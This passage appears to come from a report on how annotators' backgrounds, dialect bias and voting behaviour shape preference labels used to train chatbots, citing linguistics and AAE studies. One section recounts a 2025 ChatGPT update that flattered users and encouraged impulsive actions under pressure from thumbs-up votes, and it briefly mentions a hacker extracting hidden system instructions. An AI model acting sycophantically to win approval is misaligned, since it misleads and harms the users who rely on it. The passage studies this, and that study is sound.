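Later experiments found much closer agreement between linguists and other speakers. Sprouse and Almeida (2012), in *Assessing the reliability of textbook data in syntax*, tested all 469 judgements about American English in a popular textbook on 440 untrained participants. The participants' responses supported at least 98% of the judgements.

Because textbook examples might be unusually safe, Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida tested examples from a research journal, *Linguistic Inquiry*, in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments* (2013). They randomly drew 150 contrasts from its articles of 2001 to 2010, each pairing a sentence that linguists had marked as bad with a very similar one that they accepted. They recruited 936 people through Amazon's crowdwork site and divided them among three tasks. In the task that the researchers trust most,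 participants saw both sentences and picked the more acceptable one, much as an annotator picks between two answers. The participants agreed with the linguists on about 95% of the contrasts, with a margin of error of five to six percentage points. Across all the tasks and statistical tests, the figure ranged from 85% to 99%.

Linguists and other speakers can agree on most published contrasts without being interchangeable as judges, because many of those contrasts are very easy. Linzen and Oseki (2018), in *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*, give the example of "The bear snuffled" and "The bear snuffleds", which comes from the same textbook. Any English speaker can tell which of these is acceptable. If 90 contrasts out of 100 are this easy and the two groups agree on all of them, they can disagree on half of the remaining ten and still reach 95% agreement overall.

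Linzen and Oseki, native speakers of Hebrew and Japanese respectively, therefore picked 14 published contrasts in each language that they found questionable, and added four obvious ones for comparison. They recruited 76 Hebrew speakers and 98 Japanese speakers through Facebook to rate each sentence from 1 to 7. They told participants that a sentence could be acceptable without the approval of an official language institution, as long as it wouldn't sound out of place in a native speaker's conversation.

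The volunteers confirmed all the obvious contrasts, but only seven of the 14 doubtful ones in Hebrew and ten of the 14 in Japanese. In two of the Hebrew cases, they clearly preferred the sentence marked as unacceptable in the published article. In another, a linguist had accepted the Hebrew for "cow Swiss brown" but not for "cow brown Swiss". The volunteers rated the first 6.35 and the second 6.06. The difference is not statistically significant, and 6.06 is a high score for a phrase the linguist had rejected.

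Linzen and Oseki chose these contrasts because they doubted them, so the figures don't mean that half of all published judgements about Hebrew are wrong. They do show that a linguist who is also a native speaker can often tell which of a colleague's judgements are shaky. But 17 of the 28 suspect contrasts survived the test, so a linguist's doubts can't replace asking other speakers. Knowledge of theory is probably not enough to spot shaky judgements. All four Japanese contrasts from journals of East Asian linguistics, whose reviewers are more likely to speak Japanese, held up. The four that failed came from books and general journals. These are too few cases to prove much, but they fit the idea that reviewers can't catch bad judgements about a language they don't speak.

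How closely experts and other speakers agree also depends on the format of the test. In the journal experiment, the two sentences in a pair nearly always used the same words, so that only the grammar differed. Juzek and Häussler (2020), in *Data convergence in syntactic theory and the role of sentence pairs*, took 100 sentences from the same journal and period and had 111 Americans rate each one by itself. For 20 sentences, the ratings fell on the opposite side of the scale's midpoint from the linguists' judgements. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.457, which researchers usually call moderate. Annotators see answers side by side, but two chatbot answers seldom share their wording, so the 95% from matched sentences probably overstates how well experts and other speakers would agree on the grammar of real answers.

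Sprouse and colleagues explain that comparing two groups' judgements also can't establish who is right, because the groups may agree on a mistake, and a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. They describe two opposing suspicions from the earlier literature. Knowledge of a theory may influence how linguists judge sentences, but linguists may also be better at separating bad grammar from other reasons to dislike a sentence, such as a rare word or an implausible event.

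An example of the second skill is "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt". Everyone finds this sentence unacceptable at first. A linguist can work out that it breaks no rule of grammar (the dog chased the cat, the cat killed the rat, and the rat ate the malt) and only overloads the reader's memory. This explanation doesn't make the sentence any better for readers, but a developer who wants to know why users dislike a certain kind of answer needs someone who can give one.

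More importantly for preference labels, all these experiments test whether a sentence is possible in a variety, but most choices between chatbot answers are between sentences that are all possible. "Excessive background activity is the likely cause" and "Your phone is probably running too many apps" would both get top marks for acceptability. The choice between them depends on the reader and the purpose. Linzen and Oseki similarly point out that speakers may consistently prefer one form to another when both are grammatical.

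### Teachers and their marks

Teachers have far more practice than other speakers in judging quality. They also have practice in penalising forms from other varieties, and training doesn't reliably stop them. A 2012 study by David Johnson and Lewis VanBrackle examined raters who marked a writing exam that the state of Georgia required of university students. The raters had been trained to mark holistically, giving weight to content, development, style and vocabulary as well as mechanics. They were still harsher on essays with features typical of African American English than on essays with the usual errors of writers of standard American English. They were lenient towards errors typical of people learning English as a second language.

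An exam in formal writing can reasonably require the standard variety, so some penalty for AAE forms is expected. But this doesn't explain why the raters penalized those forms more than other departures from the standard. If they had only been enforcing the standard, they should have penalized a learner's missing article about as much as an AAE speaker's missing "is". Perhaps they excused learners because learners are visibly still learning, and attributed the AAE forms to carelessness by people who ought to know better. If so, they were unkind, and they also mistook a form from another variety for a slip.

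Teachers hired as annotators might therefore apply this penalty as well as their skill in judging whether an answer is clear and well organised. Adding "judge the answer as a whole" to the rubric may not remove it, because the Georgia raters already had a similar instruction. It would be safer to give teachers the same answer in two varieties, hidden among other tasks, and measure the difference in their marks.

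### Professional writers and machine prose

The best recent evidence that experts notice things in a text that other readers miss comes from fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), writers and AI models produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. The writers came from leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual graduate degree in creative writing. Twenty-eight of these writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI excerpts in pairs without knowing which was which.

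*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compares the judgements of MFA-trained experts and 131 lay readers. When the models worked from a prompt with instructions and examples, the odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13 for the experts and 1.82 for the lay readers, where 1 means no preference and a higher number favours the AI. The experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, labels like these would teach a reward model to score the human prose about 1.6 higher. The lay readers picked the AI excerpt for quality in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model. That corresponds to a gap of between zero and 0.5 in favour of the AI, so a reward model trained on their labels would pull a chatbot's style in the opposite direction.

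The judges also had to give reasons. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, lay judges mostly wrote about flow, organisation and clarity. When an excerpt moved them, they seldom analysed how. The experts wrote about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and how these served the piece.

The experts also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. For writing quality, kappa was 0.41 among the MFA-trained readers and 0.08, barely above chance, among the general readers. This could mean that the experts detect a real property of the text, or that they all picked up a taste in the same few programmes. They may also have favoured prose by people with the same training, since they and their colleagues wrote all the human excerpts.

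A second part of the experiment makes it clearer what the experts had noticed. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a version of ChatGPT further on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The MFA-trained readers were now predicted to choose the AI's writing 58% of the time, and the general readers 70%. An automatic detector had flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-made, but only 3% of the new ones. Among the prompted excerpts, the higher a text's detector score, the less the experts liked it. The general readers' preferences depended much less on that score.

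Much of the experts' original preference seems to have been a reaction to the mannerisms of chatbots. Measurable features of style, mainly clichés, accounted for only about 16% of the link between detection and dislike, so the experts were reacting to other things as well. The prompted models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are all from 2024, so the 82.7% figure doesn't measure current chatbots. The difference between the two groups of readers is more likely to last, since even after the extra training, the general readers favoured the AI by a wider margin than the experts did.

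Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar division among 101 readers of 1,471 stories from five older datasets. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in mood, and trained a small statistical model for each reader to predict which stories that reader would rate higher. The readers fell into two clusters. Readability and rich wording counted most in the cluster made up mostly of lay people, while the development of themes, rhetorical variety and shifts in feeling counted more in the cluster made up mostly of experts. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the lay readers and the critics had rated different stories with different questionnaires, and 68 of the 101 readers were business students who had all judged the same set of film synopses. Some of the difference between the clusters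 may come from the material.

Experts don't necessarily judge every aspect of language better than other speakers. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a language model scored passages for novelty and for whether their expressions work in context. The novelty scores predicted the preferences of both experts and crowdworkers, but the scores for working in context predicted only the crowdworkers'. Experts may forgive a fresh phrase that doesn't quite make sense. Alternatively, the model may be a poor judge of what makes sense, since it did worse at this part of the task.

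How much of this applies to chatbot answers depends on the request. Annotators who notice tired metaphors may improve a chatbot's short stories and wedding speeches. Their extra sensitivity matters less when a user needs help with a failing phone and mostly wants the qualities that the lay judges named. Even there, experts can help by catching padding and stock phrases, which can annoy anyone who reads many answers.

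### Matching the expert to the fault

For labelling, it makes sense to ask experts about the faults they can see. The engineer should judge the advice about closing apps and could ignore the wording. An editor will notice that a sentence can be read two ways, that a cover letter turns chatty halfway through, or that the third paragraph repeats the first. General readers may feel that such an answer is worse without being able to say why, and a developer needs the reason to fix the fault. But if an editor records only which answer is better overall, that choice combines these observations with the editor's view of non-standard grammar.

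A descriptive linguist is most useful before labelling starts. The linguist can write pairs of answers that differ in only one form, explain to annotators that habitual "be" isn't a mistaken "is", and mark items that native speakers are likely to disagree on. The Hebrew and Japanese results suggest that the linguist should be a native speaker of the variety, and that a group of other speakers should settle the doubtful items.

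People who don't speak a dialect can misunderstand it without noticing. In the 1970s, the linguist John Rickford asked black and white Americans whether a woman was still married if someone said "She been married", with stress on "been". Nearly all the black participants said that she was, but only a minority of the white participants did. The sentence seemed to make sense to the others, so they had no reason to ask for help. An annotator who misunderstood it in the same way would confidently prefer a response that treated the woman as divorced.

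Training can correct this error, since anyone can learn what a stressed "been" means. It is much harder to teach how often speakers use a form and how it sounds when they don't. An outsider who has learned where AAE allows speakers to leave out "is" can reject a sentence that breaks the rule, but a chatbot that left out "is" wherever the rule allows would pass that check. The same AAE speaker will say "is" in one sentence, shorten it in the next and drop it in a third, depending partly on the neighbouring words and on who is listening. AAE speakers might well hear the chatbot's answer as a parody, much as the Newcastle students balked at a question about Claire that the linguists thought was nearly fine.

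## What everyday speakers choose when asked

Research on attitudes to language since about 1960 has found that many people rate their own variety below the standard one, even though they go on speaking it with family and friends. This gives little support to the idea that everyday speakers would reward answers in their own variety if teachers and editors stopped correcting them.

### How people rate their own speech

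In 1960 the psychologist Wallace Lambert and three colleagues published an experiment from Montreal, where English speakers then held most of the best jobs. Four bilingual speakers each recorded the same passage in French and in English. Students listened to these recordings, mixed with other voices, and judged each speaker's personality. They didn't know they were hearing four people twice. If they rated a speaker as more intelligent in English than in French, the likely reason was the language, since the person was the same. Psychologists call this a matched-guise test.

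The English-speaking students rated the speakers higher on seven of 14 traits when they spoke English. The French-speaking students did so on ten, including intelligence and dependability, and rated the speakers higher in French only for kindness and religiousness. Later matched-guise tests with accents and dialects have often produced a similar split, with listeners rating speakers as more competent in the standard variety and warmer in the local one.

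The American linguist William Labov found a comparable pattern within one language. In the 1960s he gave New Yorkers two pronunciations of each of 18 words, such as "aunt" and "vase", and asked which one was correct and which one they used. He measured linguistic insecurity, the belief that one's own speech is incorrect, by counting the words for which the two answers differed. Lower-middle-class New Yorkers scored highest. In another test, listeners heard recorded sentences and guessed what job the speaker could hold. The people who used a stigmatised pronunciation most in casual speech were often the quickest to rate others lower for it. On this evidence, an annotator who leaves out "is" at home might rate the AAE battery answer no higher than an editor would.

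In a 1972 study of Norwich, the British linguist Peter Trudgill gave residents alternative pronunciations of common words, asked which one they normally used, and compared their answers with recordings he had already made of them talking. Many people in Norwich pronounce "here" much like "hair". For this vowel, 68% of the women and 22% of the men claimed a more standard pronunciation than they actually used, while 14% of the women and half of the men claimed a less standard one. Trudgill concluded that working-class speech had covert prestige, meaning that people value it but seldom admit this when asked what good speech is. Among the men of Norwich, he connected this prestige with toughness.

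The New York and Norwich results are compatible if people apply different standards to different questions. They would tend to follow the official ranking when asked which form is correct, but could answer out of loyalty to their group when asked which form they use. Annotators have to say which answer is better, which is closer to the first question, so the official ranking probably influences them more than loyalty does. Covert prestige may not extend to machines anyway, since a man who wants to sound like his friends doesn't necessarily want a machine to sound like them.

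### Chatbots that answer in dialect

Recent experiments have tested speakers' choices directly. In the largest, *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 Black Americans familiar with AAE and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans familiar with Queer slang. Each participant watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, a simulated chatbot offered the opening of an answer, and the participant chose either to use the chatbot's response or to work it out alone. The chatbot wrote standard American English for one video ("Of course, I think it's...") and the participant's variety for the other ("Fa sho, I feel like it's..."). The openings stopped before the answer, so participants could judge the chatbots only by their wording.

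The statistical results cover the 399 AAE speakers and 406 Queer slang speakers who recognised the variety the chatbot was attempting. Of the AAE speakers, 69.9% preferred the standard chatbot. They trusted it more and found it more satisfying and less frustrating, though each of these differences was only about a fifth of a standard deviation. The Queer slang speakers split almost exactly in half between the two chatbots. They found the slang chatbot more frustrating, but it also gave them a stronger sense of dealing with somebody.

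The AAE speakers favoured the standard chatbot much more in their stated choices than in their behaviour. They accepted 72% of its suggestions and 68% of the AAE chatbot's. Used as preference labels, their stated choices would produce a reward gap of about 0.8 in favour of the standard version. These labels don't record how strong each person's preference is, so many mild preferences in the same direction can look like a strong one.

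Basoah and colleagues suggest that AAE speakers reacted differently because they usually learn AAE at home as children, while people tend to pick up Queer slang later. That may be so, but the phrases also differed. The Queer slang chatbot made the standard chatbot's compliments livelier, changing "Great choice" to "Fierce choice". The AAE version shortened "I'd be happy to help you with that, I believe it's" to "I'm wit it, think it's", which drops the offer of help. One participant wrote that they enjoyed being called "diva", while the AAE chatbot used nothing comparable.

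The AAE chatbot's phrases were also far more casual than the standard chatbot's, with "Fa sho" for "Certainly" and "A'ight" for "Good day". AAE can be formal too, so participants who picked the standard chatbot may have been choosing a register rather than a dialect. About 71% of the AAE speakers in the analysis had at least a bachelor's degree, so most of them had long practice in standard English.

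In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) used whole conversations and fewer, more carefully selected judges. They started with 100 machine-written dialogues of ten turns each, with the chatbot in a role such as doctor or teacher. Three models (Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o) rewrote the chatbot's turns in AAE at low, medium and high strength. Twelve university students who had grown up around AAE and still used it often then rated the dialogues on five-point scales. The standard version scored best on every measure, with especially large leads on trustworthiness and fit with the chatbot's role. Scores generally fell as the AAE became stronger.

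Finch and colleagues got a different result when they turned Claude's versions into audio and asked eight students to rate them. The students rated an African American voice reading standard text highest, above a standard American voice reading the same words. When the text contained a little AAE, they still rated the African American voice above the standard one for warmth, similarity to themselves and how much they wanted to engage with the chatbot. An accent is part of a variety, so these students did welcome some features of their own variety from a machine. Eight students from one university can't establish what AAE speakers in general want, but the contrast suggests that judgements of written answers may not apply to voice assistants.

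A third study, *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 104 Black Americans about when, if at all, a chatbot should use AAE. It covered seven situations, including a customer-service bot, a personal assistant, a teaching avatar and software that completes emails or text messages. For each, participants could choose standard English always, AAE always, automatic matching of their own language or a switch between the two, or say they had no preference. Most answers favoured either standard English or the switch. Standard English was the favourite for emails, while automatic matching was more acceptable in text messages.

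These participants didn't reject AAE, but they wanted to decide when it appears. A preference label can't record that wish. Someone who would like a switch still has to pick one of the two battery answers, and the reward model is then trained on that pick as a judgement of the wording. On the other hand, requesting a switch in a survey takes little effort, and many who asked for one might never use it. Records of how often people used a real switch, and for what, would be better evidence.

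### Understanding, answering and caricature

Wanting a chatbot to understand one's variety is different from wanting it to write in that variety. For *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024) asked about the two separately. In autumn 2023 they surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and of Low German, a regional language of northern Germany, on how useful they would find various tools for their dialect.

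| Tool | Would find it useful if it understood dialect | Would find it useful if it answered in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant | 71% | 48% |
| Chatbot | 52% | 34% |

For both chatbots and voice assistants, support for answering in dialect was about 20 percentage points lower than support for understanding it. Support was also lower for chatbots, which fits the difference between text and speech that Finch and colleagues found.

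Shame about the dialect can't be the main explanation, because 70% of respondents valued their dialect's diversity and 43% said they would like to use it in all areas of life. Several worried that a machine would get their dialect wrong. Spelling and grammar checkers for the dialect were opposed by 59%, some of whom wanted their spelling to reflect exactly how people talk where they live. A checker would impose an arbitrary standard on a variety that doesn't have one. Low German speakers, who already have official recognition and several proposed spelling systems, were more favourable to chatbots that answer in their variety.

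The survey reached people through social media, mailing lists and heritage societies, and about a third of the respondents were active in preserving their dialect. These activists were keener than the rest on written answers in dialect, so 34% is probably too high for dialect speakers in general. The questions were about hypothetical tools, and some people may change their minds when they see a real one. But the gap between support for tools that understand dialect and support for tools that answer in it is large, and leaving out the activists hardly changed the ranking of the tools.

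AAE speakers have an equally practical reason to want to be understood. Sandoval and colleagues cite a 2020 test of commercial speech recognisers that found error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. They also cite research on the effort and frustration of adapting one's speech to a machine. A developer can improve a chatbot's understanding of AAE without deciding how it should write, since it can interpret AAE correctly and reply in standard English.

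People may also dislike a caricature of their variety, whatever they think of answers in the variety itself. One participant in the study by Basoah and colleagues wrote, "Even people who use LGBTQ slang don't talk like that constantly." This person might have liked an answer that used a word like "honey" only once.

An ordinary preference label does not record which of these wishes led to the choice. Suppose an AAE speaker writes "My phone be dying at work" and sees two answers. One, in standard English, explains why a battery runs down day after day. The other, in heavily respelled AAE, explains how to revive a phone that has just died. The user may have picked the standard answer because only it addressed the problem, because they wanted a reply in standard English, or because they found the respelling insulting. The label is the same in each case, and training on it can lead the reward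 model to score standard grammar higher.

To find the reason, a developer would have to vary one thing at a time. Asking users to choose between two standard English answers, only one of which interprets habitual "be" correctly, would test how much they value being understood. A choice between two correct answers that differ only in variety would test which variety they want to read. A choice between an AAE answer by a native speaker and a model's attempt at the same answer would measure how much they dislike caricature. The published studies cover parts of this programme, but none covers all of it.

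### Did people reject AAE or the imitation?

Basoah and colleagues attribute the AAE speakers' choice mainly to the model's failure to use AAE naturally or respectfully. Their materials lend some support to this. GPT-4 translated standard phrases into AAE, and a phrase passed if at least four of the five online workers who judged it chose AAE as the variety it made them think of. The workers could have any background, so they might know AAE only from films or the internet. The test also measured whether people could recognise a phrase as AAE, so an exaggerated phrase passes more easily than a subtle one.

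One phrase that passed, "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be", introduced an answer about the colour of a watch in a single video, where habitual "be" doesn't belong. Another, "Fa sho, it's gon' be likely it's", would be odd in any variety. The standard phrases weren't always natural either ("Good day, I would answer it's"), but awkward standard English doesn't mock anyone.

In the study by Finch and colleagues, the strongest African American English did worst. It differed mainly in its respelling, with more than three changes per turn to represent pronunciation. The researchers think this made the dialect look exaggerated and offensive. Several raters also noticed that the models tended to sound like a young man, although they were supposed to write like a middle-aged African American woman.

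Novelists and comic writers have long used respelling to make characters look uneducated. Sandoval and colleagues reproduce a passage by the model Mixtral that contains "wuz" and "tuh". Nearly all Americans pronounce "was" as "wuz", so the spelling doesn't represent anything distinctive of AAE. An annotator strongly agreed that the passage sounded like someone making fun of Black Americans.

But poor imitation can't be the whole explanation. Finch and colleagues' raters still preferred the standard English text even though they found the low and medium versions mostly grammatical and faithful to the original, and about as inoffensive. The comments that Basoah and colleagues collected also suggest that imitation mattered less than they concluded. They tagged 15.6% of AAE speakers' comments as praise for how easy the standard chatbot was to understand and 11.6% as approval of its formality,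 but only 3.4% as complaints that the AAE was unnatural and 1.4% as complaints that it was disrespectful. People don't always give their real reasons, but the reasons they gave here would mostly still apply if the AAE were flawless.

Some participants rejected the dialect itself. One wrote that the AAE chatbot sounded as if it didn't know how to speak "proper English", which reflects the linguistic insecurity Labov measured, or at least the belief behind it. Another objected to an AI using AAE at all, particularly if a programmer who isn't Black had made it do so. Neither better grammar nor a campaign to raise the status of AAE would answer that objection, since the person may be proud of the dialect and think a machine has no right to use it.

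Sandoval and colleagues come closest to a direct test because they included AAE from real people. In a separate task, 228 Black Americans judged passages in which either the original speaker or a model continued an interview or a social media post, without knowing which. For each passage, they rated their agreement with statements such as "I would be offended if a chatbot said this" from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

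For the interviews, the average offence score was −0.78 for AAE written or spoken by people and −0.86 for AAE from GPT-4o mini, so the judges found the model's version no more offensive. Standard English from radio interviews scored −1.48. The judges were less comfortable with AAE from a chatbot, even when it was authentic, than with standard English. This suggests that part of the objection is to who or what is using AAE, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because people in the AAE interviews often talked about different things from people on the radio.

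The averages also hide some poor imitations. Real interviews scored 0.18 on whether they contained features of AAE, while GPT-4o mini's text scored 1.18, so the model used the dialect more heavily than the speakers did. When Llama 3 continued social media posts, the judges slightly agreed on average (0.14) that the result mocked Black speech, while the human originals scored −0.79. Sandoval and colleagues are right that the models did much better than expected, but the result doesn't show that people want answers in this style, because the models were playing a person in a conversation, not a chatbot giving advice.

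A matched-guise test for text could largely separate the explanations. AAE speakers from several regions would answer everyday questions in both AAE and standard English, keeping the advice and level of formality the same. A model would write its own AAE versions. The researchers would tell half of the participants that a chatbot had written the answers, and the other half that a Black helpline adviser had. If people mainly dislike bad imitation, they should accept the human-written AAE under either label. If they object to a machine using AAE, they should rate the human-written AAE well when they think the adviser wrote it and badly when they think the chatbot did. If they think AAE is unsuitable for advice, they should rate it badly under both labels, but higher for advice about a party than about a bank loan.

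On present evidence, most AAE speakers would probably still choose standard English for written answers to factual questions even if the AAE were good, but by a smaller margin than 70 to 30. The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may imitate AAE more skilfully, which would remove one source of the dislike but not the others. No experiment of this kind can determine how much weight a developer should give to a preference that stigma may have shaped.

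### Votes by live users

Chatbot users can vote on answers to their own questions, whereas paid contractors have to guess what a stranger meant. In that respect, users' votes are better evidence than paid labels. But users vote right after getting the answer, usually before trying the advice. A user may upvote a confident, friendly reply that recommends closing all apps every hour and never discover that this drains the battery faster.

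*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of a failed ChatGPT update, shows how such votes can mislead a developer. The update, released in late April 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Its training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the votes probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

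Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update. It began to withdraw it three days after completing the release, and later said the launch was "the wrong call".

The testers were experienced model designers, not editors or teachers, so the episode provides little evidence about prescriptive grammar. But it resembles the fiction experiment, in which trained writers disliked machine prose that general readers enjoyed. The users in the trial may still have been right about the answers they saw. Flattery can be pleasant in one reply but tiresome or harmful over a hundred, and a vote on a single reply doesn't capture that difference.

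The update may also have made ChatGPT imitate the user's way of speaking. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted hidden instructions telling ChatGPT to match the user's tone and general manner of speaking. If users in the trial saw a model with these instructions, we can't tell from their approval whether they liked the flattery, the matching or both. Matching could also affect groups differently. A user who writes casual standard English may get a pleasantly relaxed reply, while an AAE speaker gets one that sounds like an impression of them.

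Public leaderboards collect votes from website visitors. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert votes into ratings, with a 400-point lead meaning ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. Coagulopath's *The Fate of GPT-4o*, a post on a personal blog, gives ratings of 1285 for the first version of GPT-4o and 1360 for the November 2024 version. The post infers that voters prefer the newer version 70% of the time, but a 75-point lead implies 61%.

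The site also publishes ratings that control for style. The calculation adds a term for style to the difference between the two models' ratings:

log-odds that A beats B = sA − sB + b × (style of A − style of B)

Here sA and sB are the models' ratings, on the scale of the original formula, and b measures how much voters reward a stylistic feature such as length or the number of headings. In practice, each feature has its own b. If voters tend to pick the longer answer whichever model wrote it, b for length captures that tendency and removes it from the ratings. When the site's operators introduced the method in 2024, length affected votes far more than headings, lists or bold type.

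According to Coagulopath, the November version of GPT-4o lost about 50 points once the calculation controlled for style. This doesn't show that style explains 50 of the 75 points it had gained, since other leading models fell too and the blog doesn't give a controlled rating for the first version. Preferring a longer answer also isn't always a mistake, because the extra length may include the step that fixes the phone. A statistical control for length removes some of the credit for that step along with the credit for padding.

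A 2023 experiment by Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji gives a stronger reason to distrust polish. They produced answers with deliberate flaws and had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare them. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. If judges also count a missing "is" as an error, good advice in AAE could lose to bad advice in standard English. The experiment didn't include AAE, so the size of this effect is unknown. Because the judges included experts, hiring more qualified judges may not be enough to prevent it.

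Live votes also depend on who chooses to vote. Suppose a chatbot serves two groups of users who write in different varieties, answers each group in that group's variety, and satisfies 80% of each. In the first group, 2% of satisfied users click thumbs-up and 2% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, so 80% of the votes are positive, which matches the true satisfaction rate. In the second group, satisfied users vote just as often, but 6% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. Only 57% of that group's votes are positive, although the answers are equally good.

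A reward model trained on these votes would learn to give lower scores to answers in the second group's variety. The chatbot could then raise its score by avoiding that variety, even if its speakers were happy with most of the chatbot's answers. OpenAI's account of the failed update doesn't break the votes down by language or variety, so it doesn't show whether anything like this happened there.

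The developer could correct for the difference by comparing each vote with the average for the user's own group. But if the chatbot did write the second variety badly, this correction would hide the fault. To find out, the developer would have to ask a random sample of users from both groups for a rating, including those who never press either button.

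## How far an annotator's background changes the label

A developer's choice of annotators matters little unless people from different backgrounds label the same text differently. Researchers first tested whether they do on ratings of offensive language, which companies use to train social media filters. The best-known results predate ChatGPT, but they deal with dialect directly, which the large datasets of chatbot preferences don't.

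### Ratings of offensive language

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. The more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American English (AAE), the more likely the workers were to have called it offensive or abusive, with correlations of 0.42 in one collection and 0.35 in the other. The researchers then trained a filter on the first collection. Among tweets that the workers had not called offensive, the filter flagged as offensive 46% of those in AAE and 9% of those in English typical of white Americans.

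The correlations alone don't show that the workers misjudged AAE, because the tweets also differed in content. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which three separate groups of workers rated the same 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text. Another also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third was told to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the AAE tweets.

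| What the workers learned | Could offend anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Information about dialect clearly reduced how often workers said "yes" about other people's reactions. Its effect on "yes" answers about their own reactions was too small to be statistically significant. Many workers seem to have changed their guess about other people more than their own reaction. This finding is still useful for preference labels, since a paid annotator also has to guess what a stranger would like.

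A note on the screen is easy to add, but it may have worked without teaching annotators anything about AAE. The dialect instructions also mentioned race, and three-quarters of the workers were white. As Sap and colleagues acknowledge, some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. For the same reason, an annotator might pick an AAE answer to the battery question, although the surveys of AAE speakers suggest that most of them would prefer the standard English one.

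A follow-up study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and another 173 rate 571 posts, and measured the raters' politics and beliefs. One scale measured linguistic purism, the belief that there is a "correct" way to use English, which is close to what prescriptive experts are hired to uphold. The researchers expected white raters and purists to find African American English more offensive, but neither effect was statistically significant. Purists were only slightly more offended by swearing.

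An editor can think a sentence is wrong without being offended by it, so the finding about purists doesn't show that they would treat the two battery answers alike. They might penalise AAE much more when asked which answer is better written.

In the 2021 results, raters' racist beliefs were linked much more strongly to their ratings of posts hostile to Black people than to their ratings of posts in AAE. For posts hostile to Black people, scores on a scale of racist beliefs correlated at −0.51 with ratings of offensiveness, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. For AAE posts without swearing, the same scores correlated at 0.09 with ratings of how racist the posts were, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and had no significant link with ratings of offensiveness. People often summarise these results by saying that raters with racist beliefs find AAE more toxic,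 and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) still repeats this as evidence about current moderation systems, although the link is weak.

*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) treated language models as extra annotators and checked whose offensiveness ratings they came closest to, among the ten largest demographic groups in an international dataset. When the models were calibrated on other datasets, they consistently came closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and were furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, but the pattern differed from model to model when they were calibrated on the international dataset. Casilli found that most click workers are under 30 and live in low-wage countries. If a company replaced such workers with a model, the new labels might well reflect the taste of a different group, even if nobody intended that.

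### Preferences in many countries

Choosing between chatbot answers is a different task from rating a tweet as offensive, and the main evidence on it comes from two large projects. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants opened each conversation with their own prompt, saw up to four answers from different models and rated them on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Unlike most commercial annotators, they had no guidelines on what makes a good answer.

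Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of several qualities on a scale from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, and most people gave similar scores. Alignment with values averaged 54, with scores spread over most of the scale. People from many countries agree that a chatbot should be fluent, but the ratings don't show which variety of a language they count as fluent. The sample also leans towards educated Westerners, and participants' ratings were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for their choices.

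Another weakness of PRISM as a test of background is that each prompt had only one rater. If Kenyans gave lower ratings than Danes, they might have had stricter standards, or they might have asked about Kenya and received worse answers. Kirk and colleagues found that background had some influence on what people talked about, although a mixture of people discussed every topic.

The second project, Meta's Community Alignment dataset, avoids this problem for part of its data by having many people judge the same answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes how the dataset was built and compares it with PRISM.

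| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Countries | 75 countries of birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Meta's annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They chose the best of four answers and explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons.

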